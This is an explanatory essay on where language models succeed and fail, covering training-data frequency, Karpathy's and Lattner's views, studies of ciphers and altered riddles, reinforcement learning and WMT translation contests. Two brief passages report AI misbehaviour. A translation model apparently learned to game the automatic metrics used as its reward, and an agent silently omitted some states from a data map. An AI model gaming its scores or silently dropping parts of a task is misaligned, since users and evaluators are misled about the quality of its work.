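# Where language models are reliable and where they fail: documented knowledge, novel engineering and new abstractions

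## What is the claim, and what does it predict?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, and programmers now use them to write much of their software. Many engineers think these models do well on work that people have often done and widely documented, such as translation or a standard web application, but produce rough, error-prone drafts when a system or an idea is new. If they are right, this affects which jobs to give a model and how closely to check the results. It also matters for forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, since much of research is work that nobody has done before.

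Andrej Karpathy and Chris Lattner have each publicly argued a version of the claim. Karpathy is a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, and Lattner created the LLVM compiler framework and the Swift programming language. Their versions differ, and each combines claims that could be true or false independently.

### Models, agents and tests

In the pre-training stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text and code, most of it from the internet. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that the weights hold only a "hazy recollection" of those documents. Text that a user supplies with the task is more accessible, because the model can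 draw on it directly in its context window. The mix of text and code that a model learned from is its training distribution, in which some patterns are very common and others hardly occur. A task is familiar to a model when the training data held many worked examples of it.

In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check picks out the successful attempts, and training makes the steps in those attempts more likely. Karpathy describes this as the major new training stage of 2025, in a remark recorded in the programmer Simon Willison's *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*. It suits tasks that the model can restart, try a great many times and have scored automatically each time, such as puzzles in mathematics and code. What a model has "seen" therefore includes its practice as well as the text it was trained on, which makes it harder to say how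 familiar a task is.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command. A program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues until it signals that its turn is over. *Coding Agents Are Easy, Actually* adds that developers use reinforcement learning to train models to work this way.

Much of an agent's usefulness depends on the results it gets back, and the most useful results often come from a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and check the output against the expected result. An agent can change the code, run the suite, see which tests fail and try again. In March 2026 Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch, Karpathy's system for running automated experiments, to speed up Liquid, a program that fills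 in web page templates. Hundreds of people had already tuned Liquid over 20 years, but about 120 experiments made it 53% faster on its benchmark. Willison thought this would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 existing tests, which show at once when a faster version has broken something. A verifier is anything that checks a result automatically, such as a test suite, a compiler or a proof checker.

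The standard example of familiar programming is the CRUD application, which creates, reads, updates and deletes records in a database. A clinic's appointment book and a shop's stock list are both CRUD applications, and public code collections contain a great many like them.

Familiarity also makes models' abilities harder to measure. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Sometimes a benchmark's tasks or answers were in the training data, a problem called contamination. The model may then be recalling answers, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new tasks of the same kind.

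### Karpathy's account of nanochat

In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of mostly Python code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT-style chatbot. Training one costs around $100 in rented computing. He wrote the code in a little over a month, largely by hand with the help of autocomplete. He said on X that the coding agents he tried were "net unhelpful", and Patel asked him why.

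Karpathy answered that agents were very good at boilerplate, the near-identical code that programmers copy between projects, and at whatever occurs often on the internet, because the training sets contain many examples of it. He had let them write part of the code that generates nanochat's report. He had also relied on models when he rewrote the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, in Rust, which he did not know well. He had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to check the new version against. There is also a great deal of Rust code for models to have learned from.

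Karpathy's main example of failure came from the code that trains nanochat on eight graphics processors at once. Each processor handles its own share of the data and computes a gradient, a set of small changes to the weights that would reduce the error. The processors have to combine their gradients before the weights change. PyTorch, the library that nanochat uses, offers a standard container for this called Distributed Data Parallel, which exchanges the gradients automatically while the processors compute them. Karpathy did not need it because he had written his own synchronisation routine inside the optimizer, the code that applies the changes. The models kept trying to bring the standard container back. They also called outdated functions and added error handling he did not want. "They kept thinking I'm writing normal code, and I'm not," he said.

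Later in the conversation, Karpathy said more broadly that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before". His example supports a narrower claim, that models have trouble putting known techniques together in an unfamiliar arrangement. Combining gradients by hand is an old technique, and Karpathy said he had the whole design in his head before he began. When Patel objected that the refinements Karpathy was adding to nanochat were already in papers and perhaps in public code, Karpathy agreed that the models had some knowledge of them, but said the models could not fit them into a repository with its own style and assumptions. The models kept replacing the pattern he had chosen with a very common one. The example gives little evidence about whether a model could invent a new technique.

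The success with Rust is just as hard to interpret. The language was common, a working version already existed and there were tests, and any of these might have been enough for the model to succeed. Karpathy's account is also one engineer's recollection, with no count of attempts for either the success or the failure.

### The revision

The verdict on agents soon changed. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 26 February, he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". His example, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video analysis dashboard that would have taken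 him a weekend three months earlier and took an agent 30 minutes. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, another programmer noticed the same jump and roughly estimated that agents helped with 20% of coding effort the previous August and about 60% after the jump.

The models that failed on nanochat were therefore replaced by better ones within about two months. It is less clear whether the pattern behind the failures also went away, because models can improve at both familiar and new work while the gap between the two stays as wide as before. Karpathy continued to report similar problems. In the winter he complained that models built on wrong assumptions without checking them, and that they wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In an April 2026 talk, published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he said that models could not simplify microGPT, his attempt to fit the training and running of a small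 language model into one short file, however often he asked.

But some of his examples involve familiar work. An agent working on his web application MenuGen matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although people often use one address to sign in and another to pay. Sign-in and payment are very common web programming tasks. In November 2026 he spent seven hours having Claude Opus 5.5 build a data map of the United States (O'Shei, 2026, *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift*). The agent wrote 45,000 lines of code and reconciled public data from 31 federal agencies, which O'Shei thinks would normally take weeks. It also silently left out a few states and territories. Merging public datasets is common work too, and counting the states would have revealed the mistake.

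Karpathy joined Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026), after making his February and April statements. He was working there in June when he said, on the release of Claude Fable 5, that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap", so that remark deserves a little more caution.

His explanation had also changed. In October 2025 he drew the boundary around what exists on the internet. By April he thought the boundary also depended on whether a task can be verified and whether it is valuable enough for developers to build practice environments for it. Karpathy (2026) wrote on X that a user is either inside the training distribution and flying, or "off-roading in the jungle with a machete". He added that he was still not fully satisfied with this account.

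### Lattner on inventing abstractions

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) made a more general argument that February, in response to a compiler that Anthropic's model had just written. Lattner calls language models "distribution followers", meaning that they learn patterns across a large body of existing work and generate solutions near its centre. He compares this with writing Shakespearean prose, which a model can do because Shakespeare occupies a dense region of the training distribution.

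"Implementing known abstractions is not the same as inventing new ones," he continues. An abstraction is a named concept, interface or representation that hides detail and can be reused in many places. One example from Lattner's field is the intermediate representation, an internal language between the code a programmer writes and the instructions a processor runs. Once a compiler framework has one, the designer of a new programming language only needs to translate it into that internal language, and the framework can then produce instructions for every processor it supports. Lattner credits progress in compilers much more to conceptual leaps of this sort than to the quick assembly of standard components.

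Another reason for his doubt is that no measure of success is available yet for a new abstraction: "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist." Agents do well when success is measurable, because they can keep refining a program until it compiles, passes its tests or runs faster.

These two reasons lead to different predictions. If models stay near the centre of past work because of the way they learn, they should fail to invent even where a verifier could recognise a good invention. If the obstacle is the lack of a verifier, they should succeed wherever somebody can supply one, for instance where a better representation would make a program measurably faster. Lattner's practical advice, to leave rewrites and migrations to models and put human effort into design, does not depend on which reason is right. But one compiler is weak evidence about invention, because someone who asks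 for a C compiler is not asking for a new abstraction.

### Three claims and the evidence against each

Put together, the two engineers' views contain a claim about frequency, a claim about new systems and a claim about abstractions.

The frequency claim is that a model is more reliable on things that appeared more often in its training data. Reliability is the share of attempts that pass an independent check, preferably held-out tests, which the model never sees while it works. The claim predicts that a model will solve the same exercise more often in a common programming language than in a rare one. Equal success on matched exercises would count against it, provided they were hard enough for the model to fail some of them, since otherwise no difference could appear. If the gap closed once the rare language's manual was in the model's context window, frequency would limit only what the model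 must recall from its weights, and supplying the manual would be an easy remedy. Karpathy gives chess as one example, because GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He attributes much of the improvement to a large quantity of chess data that OpenAI added to the training set, although some people took it for general progress. The example is suggestive, but the two models differed in many other ways.

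On the new-systems claim, reliability also falls when the system a model has to build is new to it, even if every part is common. Nanochat is the main example. The claim would be in doubt if agents built systems absent from their training data as reliably as familiar systems of the same size, given equally complete specifications and equally good tests. It is hard to know which systems were absent, because developers seldom publish their training data. A defender of the claim could therefore argue in a circle, counting every success as inside the training distribution and every failure as outside it. Karpathy's image of the jungle could be used this way. The claim is testable only if somebody classifies the tasks as familiar or new before the model attempts them.

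The abstraction claim is that models do not produce abstractions that nobody knew before. One clear counterexample would refute it. The model would have to supply, without a person suggesting it, a reusable concept, interface or representation with no precedent in earlier work. A new proof or a faster program would not be enough alone, because known ideas may suffice for either. A weaker version of the claim is that models invent abstractions much less often than skilled people given the same opportunity. A single counterexample would not refute this version, and testing it would require counting how often models and people invent abstractions.

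None of the three implies the others. A model could perform poorly in rare languages and still occasionally come up with a useful new concept. Agents could also come to build unfamiliar systems reliably while using only abstractions that people created.

New systems also tend to differ from familiar ones in other ways, and there are three rival explanations for the failures. First, a new system usually takes more steps to build, and small chances of error add up over many steps. Second, people who want something unusual often leave out some of its requirements, including security and ease of maintenance. In *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), the engineer Alex Ewerlöf counts these two among the main costs of running software. Third, new work often has no verifier yet to report errors, and Ewerlöf credits the success of coding agents to the loop that feeds their errors back to them.

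## Why would a model do better on what it has seen often?

Pre-training improves a model's predictions by reducing a single number, the loss. Before each token of a training text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Over a text of T tokens, the average loss is

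L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it.

The model's average loss is L = Σₖ πₖℓₖ, where πₖ is the share of tokens that belong to pattern k and ℓₖ is the average loss on that pattern. Suppose one pattern makes up a hundredth of the training text and another a millionth. Cutting the loss on the common pattern by 1 lowers L by 0.01, while the same cut on the rare pattern lowers L by 0.000001, which is 10,000 times less. The adjustments to the weights scale with frequency in the same way, so early in training they mostly improve predictions on the common patterns.

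A model might still learn the rare patterns later, when it has little left to gain on the common ones. Whether it does depends on its size, according to Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They analysed small networks that learn a mixture of tasks. To do well on a task, a network has to represent several features of its input, and some features reduce the loss more than others. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task times the amount by which the feature reduces the loss on that task.

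In a simple example, two equally complex tasks make up 95% and 5% of the data, and the features of each have values of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its value multiplied by its task's share of the data. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's most important feature has a utility of only 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns all four from the common task and none from the rare one, however long it trains. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's main feature.

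Huang and colleagues pre-trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text. They mixed examples of two invented tasks into the text, at rates from about 1,000 examples per training batch down to one example every ten batches. The models learned the more frequent tasks first, and at low frequencies only the larger models learned to solve examples they had not trained on. Bunching the examples together made learning worse even when their total number stayed the same. Between bunches, updates from other text probably erased part of what a model had learned, especially in small models.

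Even the largest of these models is small by current standards. Still, the result suggests how frequency could continue to matter as models get larger. A larger model can learn things that are too rare for a smaller one and still do worst on whatever is rarest.

### The pull of the usual answer

A model can also make mistakes on things it has learned if there is a much more common alternative. For example, Karpathy's models kept restoring PyTorch's standard container for gradients. Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of what may be happening. Under this rule, the odds between two possibilities after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one possibility than the other.

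Suppose that programmers solve some problem with the usual design 99 times in 100 and with an unusual design once. Suppose also that the surrounding code is 20 times as likely to occur around the unusual design as around the usual one. By Bayes' rule, the odds for the unusual design are then 1/99 × 20 = 20/99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. A predictor that follows the rule will still give the usual design a probability of about 83%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the odds for the unusual design to 400/99 and its probability to about 80%.

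The output also depends on how the model turns probabilities into text. About one draft in six uses the right design if the model samples in proportion to the probabilities, but none do if it always takes the most probable option.

The 17% estimate is correct for code on the internet, because most programs with similar surrounding code use the usual design. But engineers do not pick their projects at random from the internet, and an engineer with a reason to build something unusual will keep meeting cases where the base rate misleads the model. An explicit instruction usually shifts the odds by far more than a factor of 20, which is one reason to state unusual choices instead of leaving the model to infer them from the code.

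The calculation idealises what a network does. A network passes numbers through many layers of arithmetic shaped by training, with no table of base rates, and the result may or may not resemble Bayes' rule. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, use the rule as a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the behaviour of a complicated one. On a logarithmic scale, the rule adds the evidence to the prior odds, so removing the evidence should reveal the prior. The study gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which of 26 alphabet shifts had produced each string. Nothing in the strings favoured any shift, but all three models clearly favoured some. Gemma 3 4B put most of its probability around a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three. Llama 3.2 3B spread its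 probability more widely and leaned towards larger shifts. Models do seem to have built-in preferences, but frequency on the internet is unlikely to explain all of them, since the preferences differ between models.

### Rare facts, rare ciphers and base 9

Facts offer the simplest test of frequency, because a model cannot work out where somebody was born if it never learned it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, 2022) counted the pre-training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. When the researchers removed some of these documents and retrained a model, it did worse on the affected questions. Giving models relevant documents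 along with the question made their accuracy depend less on how many such documents were in the training data.

Less obviously, frequency can also matter when a rule fixes the answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression* and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, though the rule is equally simple. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English of roughly the right length, as one would expect from a system that fills gaps in its decoding with likely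 text.

McCoy and colleagues separated the frequency of the task from the probability of the particular text that goes in or comes out. GPT-4's accuracy depended on all of these:

| Task | What varied | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the correct answer | 51% | 13% |
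| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The drop for unlikely answers also occurs in programming, where a model may have seen a kind of task many times and still make mistakes when the correct code looks unusual.

Also in 2023, *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar tasks with one assumption changed. The changes included addition in bases other than ten and a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The models in the 2023 study did clearly worse under the changed assumptions, though usually better than chance, so they had learned some of the general procedure along with the usual answers. Most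 people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so worse performance alone does not show that models and people go wrong for different reasons.

### Later repetitions

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on its preview version. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared, but it came back when the tasks got harder. For instance, o1 sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into normal order, but did worse on reverse order when all the words began with the same letter. It was also still more accurate when the correct answer was more likely, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Sometimes the rarer task only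 took more reasoning. o1 got nearly everything right when making acronyms from either the first or second letter of each word, but used far more tokens for the second.

Reasoning probably improves results because it breaks a rare task into common steps. A model that has hardly ever seen a cipher with a shift of 12 can still decode one by counting back through the alphabet, one letter at a time.

By 2025 the rare ciphers were close to solved. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested every shift from 1 to 25 on seven-letter words. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of them and GPT-4o 80%. The reasoning model o3-mini, from early 2025, decoded 98% at its highest effort setting. It missed only about ten of 625, so it cannot have done badly on many of the uncommon shifts. However, the test used only words to which a language model assigns high probability, so it does not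 measure the weakness that remained in o1.

Models have also become better at working with changed assumptions. *Executable Counterfactuals* separates problems that only require applying a changed assumption, such as doing arithmetic in base 9, from those that also require working out a hidden value from a known result. On school-level word problems, GPT-4o solved 93% of the first kind and 69% of the second.

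Altered versions of famous riddles have remained a more reliable source of errors. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so that no trick is needed. On 30 such pairs, nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The researchers also gave the models the opening of each real riddle to test whether they could recite the rest. Models did better on a riddle they could recite and worse on its altered version, which fits the Bayesian picture of a strong prior outweighing the evidence in the prompt.

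The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all answered with extended reasoning switched off. Reasoning does not always help, though. One puzzle in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) begins with a permanently infertile pair of rabbits, so the population never grows. A reasoning model reinterpreted the pair as only temporarily infertile and gave the Fibonacci sequence, which is the answer to the famous version. A model without extended reasoning got it right. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) changed one condition in elementary problems and found that accuracy often fell by more than 60%. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) and *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) report similar failures on altered logic puzzles.

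How large the effect is in the best reasoning models of late 2026 is uncertain, since they are newer than all of these models. The puzzles are also designed to mislead, each copying nearly all the wording of a text found on a great many web pages but reversing one detail. Little engineering work is like that, although code that departs from a standard pattern in one place comes fairly close.

### Procedures that carry over

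To solve a problem, a model seems to need a method that is common in its training data, but the particular answer can be new. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Laura Ruis and colleagues, estimated which of five million pre-training documents had most affected the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics problems, they seldom did, but many contained a method, such as a formula or a piece of code for finding the slope of a line. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type.

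In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) looked for reusable methods inside the models. Suppose a user wants a Java program that adds up the digits of a number. The model might represent "add up the digits" and "Java" separately, or it might represent the whole request as one item. Only in the first case could it reuse what it knows about adding up digits in every programming language.

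The prompts in this study had two parts, a description of the task and a closing instruction about format that was the same for every task. As a model reads, it computes numbers called activations at each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. The researchers let a model read the whole prompt and then blocked its access to the description, so the only information it still had about the task was in the activations at the closing instruction. They tried this on 26 models, with 31 functions in each of 10 programming languages. The best coding models could still write many of the programs.

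Next, the researchers tried to change the task by editing those activations. Their hypothesis was that the activations, Z, are roughly a sum of separate contributions:

Z ≈ Z₀ + Z(function) + Z(language) + Z(strategy)

Z₀ is what all tasks have in common, and the strategy is the choice between a loop and recursion, in which a function calls itself. If this is right, subtracting the activations for "add the digits in C" from those for "multiply the digits in C" should cancel C's contribution and leave only the change of function, from adding to multiplying. The researchers averaged such differences over several languages, leaving out the one they wanted to test, such as Java. They then added the average to the activations of a model that had read a request to add digits in Java. If the model wrote a working Java program that multiplied the digits, the edit had carried over to a language that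 wasn't used to compute it.

This worked in most cases. The researchers could also start from a prompt that named neither a function nor a language, add one edit for the function and another for the language, and get the right program in the right language. Adding a third edit for strategy was much less reliable. Random edits of the same size did not produce the requested programs, and the method failed on Pythia, an older model with little training on code. The editing experiments used only four simple functions on the digits of a number. The same edits mostly failed in another model, Mistral Small 3.2, so not every model stores this information in the same place.

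Finally, the researchers tested whether a model that learns something in one programming language can use it in others. They made up names for four small algorithms, such as "vantril" for counting the different digits in a number. They then trained models further on nine Python examples of a single algorithm. The more capable models could then write the algorithm in several of the nine other languages, but Pythia learned it only in Python.

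This makes it harder to say what counts as rare. Very few people may have published an OCaml program that counts the different digits in a number, but there is plenty of material on OCaml and on counting distinct things. A model that represents the two separately needs each to be common, but doesn't need examples that combine them. But the made-up algorithms don't show that models can learn a deeply new method from nine examples, because they only gave new names to familiar operations.

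Even here, one model fell back on the usual answer. Another of the algorithms, "kanex", adds one to each digit before summing. The researchers showed Gemma-4-31B a kanex program in one language, copied the resulting activations into a prompt without the program, and asked for the program in a different language. It wrote kanex correctly in 42 of 50 cases. When they instead copied an average of the activations from several languages, the model dropped the extra step and wrote the ordinary digit sum in all ten languages. Three other models mostly kept the extra step.

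### What reinforcement learning changes

Pre-training gives a correct but unusual answer little weight, because few people have written it down. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses a verifier's scores instead. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the most widely used method, which compares several attempts at the same problem and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The score doesn't depend on how often an answer appears on the internet, and developers choose how often each kind of task comes up.

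Frequency still matters indirectly, because practice can only strengthen successes that the model produces. In the earlier example, the unusual design had a probability of 17%, so the chance that it appears at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.83⁸, or about 77%. If the verifier accepts it and rejects the usual design, practice should soon make the model prefer it. A design with a probability of one in a thousand will appear in eight attempts less than 1% of the time. When all eight attempts fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Practice can therefore correct a moderate preference for the usual design much more easily than it can teach a design the model almost never produces.

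Most of the experiments fit this account. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The gains in physics and mathematics came mostly from finishing within the token limit and getting more of the finished answers right. Problems that the earlier version got wrong in all eight tries accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of the gains. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success on a single try by 2.1 points, but that the original model solved more problems in 64 tries.

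The question is not settled. Yang also mentions work in which longer training did expand the set of problems a model could solve, and none of these models is close in size to the leading ones. In any case, the frequency claim is about reliability. A model that used to produce the right design in one draft out of six and now produces it nearly every time is much more useful to an engineer, even if it can't produce any design it couldn't produce before.

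How much practice adds also depends on how much the model has already learned by imitation. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) reports that a model nearly solved a benchmark after training on 1,200 worked examples. Reinforcement learning afterwards added 0.22 points on problems of the same kind, which could be noise, and 0.33 points on problems of a different kind. The remaining errors were mostly the same from one attempt to the next, so reinforcement learning had little to select from. Practice can add much more when the model starts with a score near zero. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model practised on Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The paper cautions that this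 alone does not establish a better ability to verify programs.

Models still tend towards the usual answer after practice on ordinary problems. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models that had been trained with reinforcement learning. On problems with a rule that contradicted what they had learned, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller. The best evidence of a broader benefit is still o1's improvement on rare variants of common tasks, but OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, and some of the practice may have been on puzzles much like the tests. Reinforcement learning probably makes a model depend less on what is common on the internet, but also makes it depend on what its developers chose to have it practise.

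## How reliable are models on translation and standard web applications?

Translation and standard web applications are the usual examples of work that language models do well, and few engineers dispute them. But "reliable" can mean either that most of a model's attempts pass a check, or that it succeeds every time, so people can use the results without checking them.

The difference in reliability grows with the size of the job. If each part of a job is right with probability p and the parts fail independently, all n parts are right with probability pⁿ. A model that gets each part right 95% of the time completes a 20-part job correctly 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. At 99% per part, it does so 82% of the time.

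Failures tend to cluster, and the pattern affects how much users have to check. Suppose two models each pass 90% of a set of tasks, but one always fails on the same tenth and the other fails on a different tenth each time. Users of the first model can learn which tasks to do themselves and trust it with the rest. Users of the second have to check everything, although they can often fix a failure by trying again.

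### Translation between widely used languages

Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest in which researchers and companies translate the same new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which had 60 systems and human judging for 16 language pairs. The organisers looked for the most recent texts available to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. For news, speech and social media, they kept the documents that a difficulty estimator rated hardest, so the scores probably understate how well the systems do on ordinary text.

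For 14 of the pairs, professional annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each error in a passage as minor or major and then scoring the passage from 0 to 100. The English passages averaged about 110 words. A system's result is its average score over all passages, so it measures how well the system usually translates.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. It was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs and matched or beat the human translation in 10. These are some of the average scores for translation from English, with Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of a strong general model that did less well:

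| Into | Best system | Human translation | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | 75.9 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | 86.9 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 94.2 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 | 85.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 | 83.2 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | 79.3 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 47.8 |

Different annotators judged each language, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Professional translators produced the human translations, but without the rounds of editing that a published book or a sworn document gets, so they are a weaker baseline than one might expect. The annotators' taste in style may also have affected the scores.

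Even the top system for a language often scored below 90 on individual passages, although for most passages at least one system scored 90 or more. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) calculates that choosing the translation the judges liked best for each paragraph would give an average of 98.9 for Chinese, about ten points above the best single system. Part of that gap is luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the Chinese annotators agreed with each other only weakly. Still, the gap suggests that current systems can avoid many of the remaining errors, but that no one system avoids them all.

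Speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. Special test sets also revealed weaknesses with non-standard spelling and slang, technical terms, complex sentences and grammatical gender. Surprisingly, fiction got the highest scores, but the organisers had not selected the stories for difficulty, and annotators who look for errors may give full marks to a correct but dull translation.

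### Languages with less text behind them

If the frequency claim is right, models should do worse in languages with less training text, and they did in Icelandic and Estonian. Claude 4 came within two points of the human translation in Ukrainian but fell 40 points short in Icelandic. Smaller models fell even further behind. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 14 points below the human translation in Serbian and 71 below in Icelandic, which fits the finding of Huang and colleagues that small models are the first to miss rare material. But TowerPlus-9B, a small open model tuned for translation, beat Claude 4 in Icelandic with a score of 57.4.

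Bhojpuri is an exception. The web has far less text in Bhojpuri than in Japanese, but Gemini beat the human translation in Bhojpuri and not in Japanese. One possible reason is that Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi, so much of what a model learns from Hindi carries over.

None of the systems produced usable translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The best system scored 9.8 out of 100. The human translation scored only 9.6, and the annotators hardly agreed with each other, so the judging or the human translation may also have been flawed. But the systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai, which is hard to blame on the judges.

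This again looks like models defaulting to the usual answer, here by replacing a rarer language with a more common related one. Asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Several systems that ranked near the top elsewhere scored below 5 on this pair, although GPT-4.1 nearly matched the human translation. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and more text is available in Latin. When the task called for Cyrillic, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 99.7% of its words in Latin letters. The leading models did so for about 2% of their words, mostly web addresses and names that belong in Latin letters.

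The same problem turned up in the 2026 contest, for which Kanojia and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and smaller open models, translate 3,277 documents with up to five prompts each. They then used automatic quality scores to choose the best translation of each document. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. Kazakh isn't related to Russian, but both Kazakh and Belarusian have a neighbouring language with far more training text.

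These counts don't give the error rate of any one model, because the selection step picked from a mixture of outputs and sometimes chose fluent Russian over a correct Kazakh version. They do show that a check can have the same weakness as the system it checks, since the scoring models gave high scores to fluent text without testing whether it was in the right language. After the researchers added a penalty for the wrong language, the final selection no longer had this problem.

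Human judges later rated that final selection as highly as the strongest competitors when it came from a leading model, but up to 17 points lower when it came from a smaller one. In documents with HTML or JSON markup, more than a third of the candidate translations had a different number of elements from the original, which would break a web page or software that depended on those elements. WMT (2026) also planned to test whether systems follow instructions, such as to use a glossary or a formal tone.

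Translation is a familiar task but has no fully dependable verifier, and automatic scores were misleading again in 2025. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic measures for all but one of the language pairs, but human judges placed it clearly below Gemini overall. Its developers had used similar measures as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model had probably learned to score well on them as well as to translate.

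### Porting a program to another language

Porting means translating a program from one programming language to another. A good verifier is usually available, and the original program is a complete specification. If the documentation doesn't cover empty files, for example, an engineer or agent can read the old code or run it to find out how it handles them. They can also generate as many tests as they want by running the original on different inputs and recording its output. Two of the rival explanations for failure, unstated requirements and the lack of a verifier, therefore don't apply to porting. Karpathy's tokenizer rewrite had the same advantages. Rebuilding a program without its source code is harder, because an engineer or agent can only observe its behaviour.

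In February 2026 Andreas Kling (2026) described porting part of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird web browser, from C++ to Rust. This part turns JavaScript code into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine runs. Kling directed two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with hundreds of small prompts, and decided himself what to port, in which order and what the Rust should look like. Afterwards he had different models look for mistakes.

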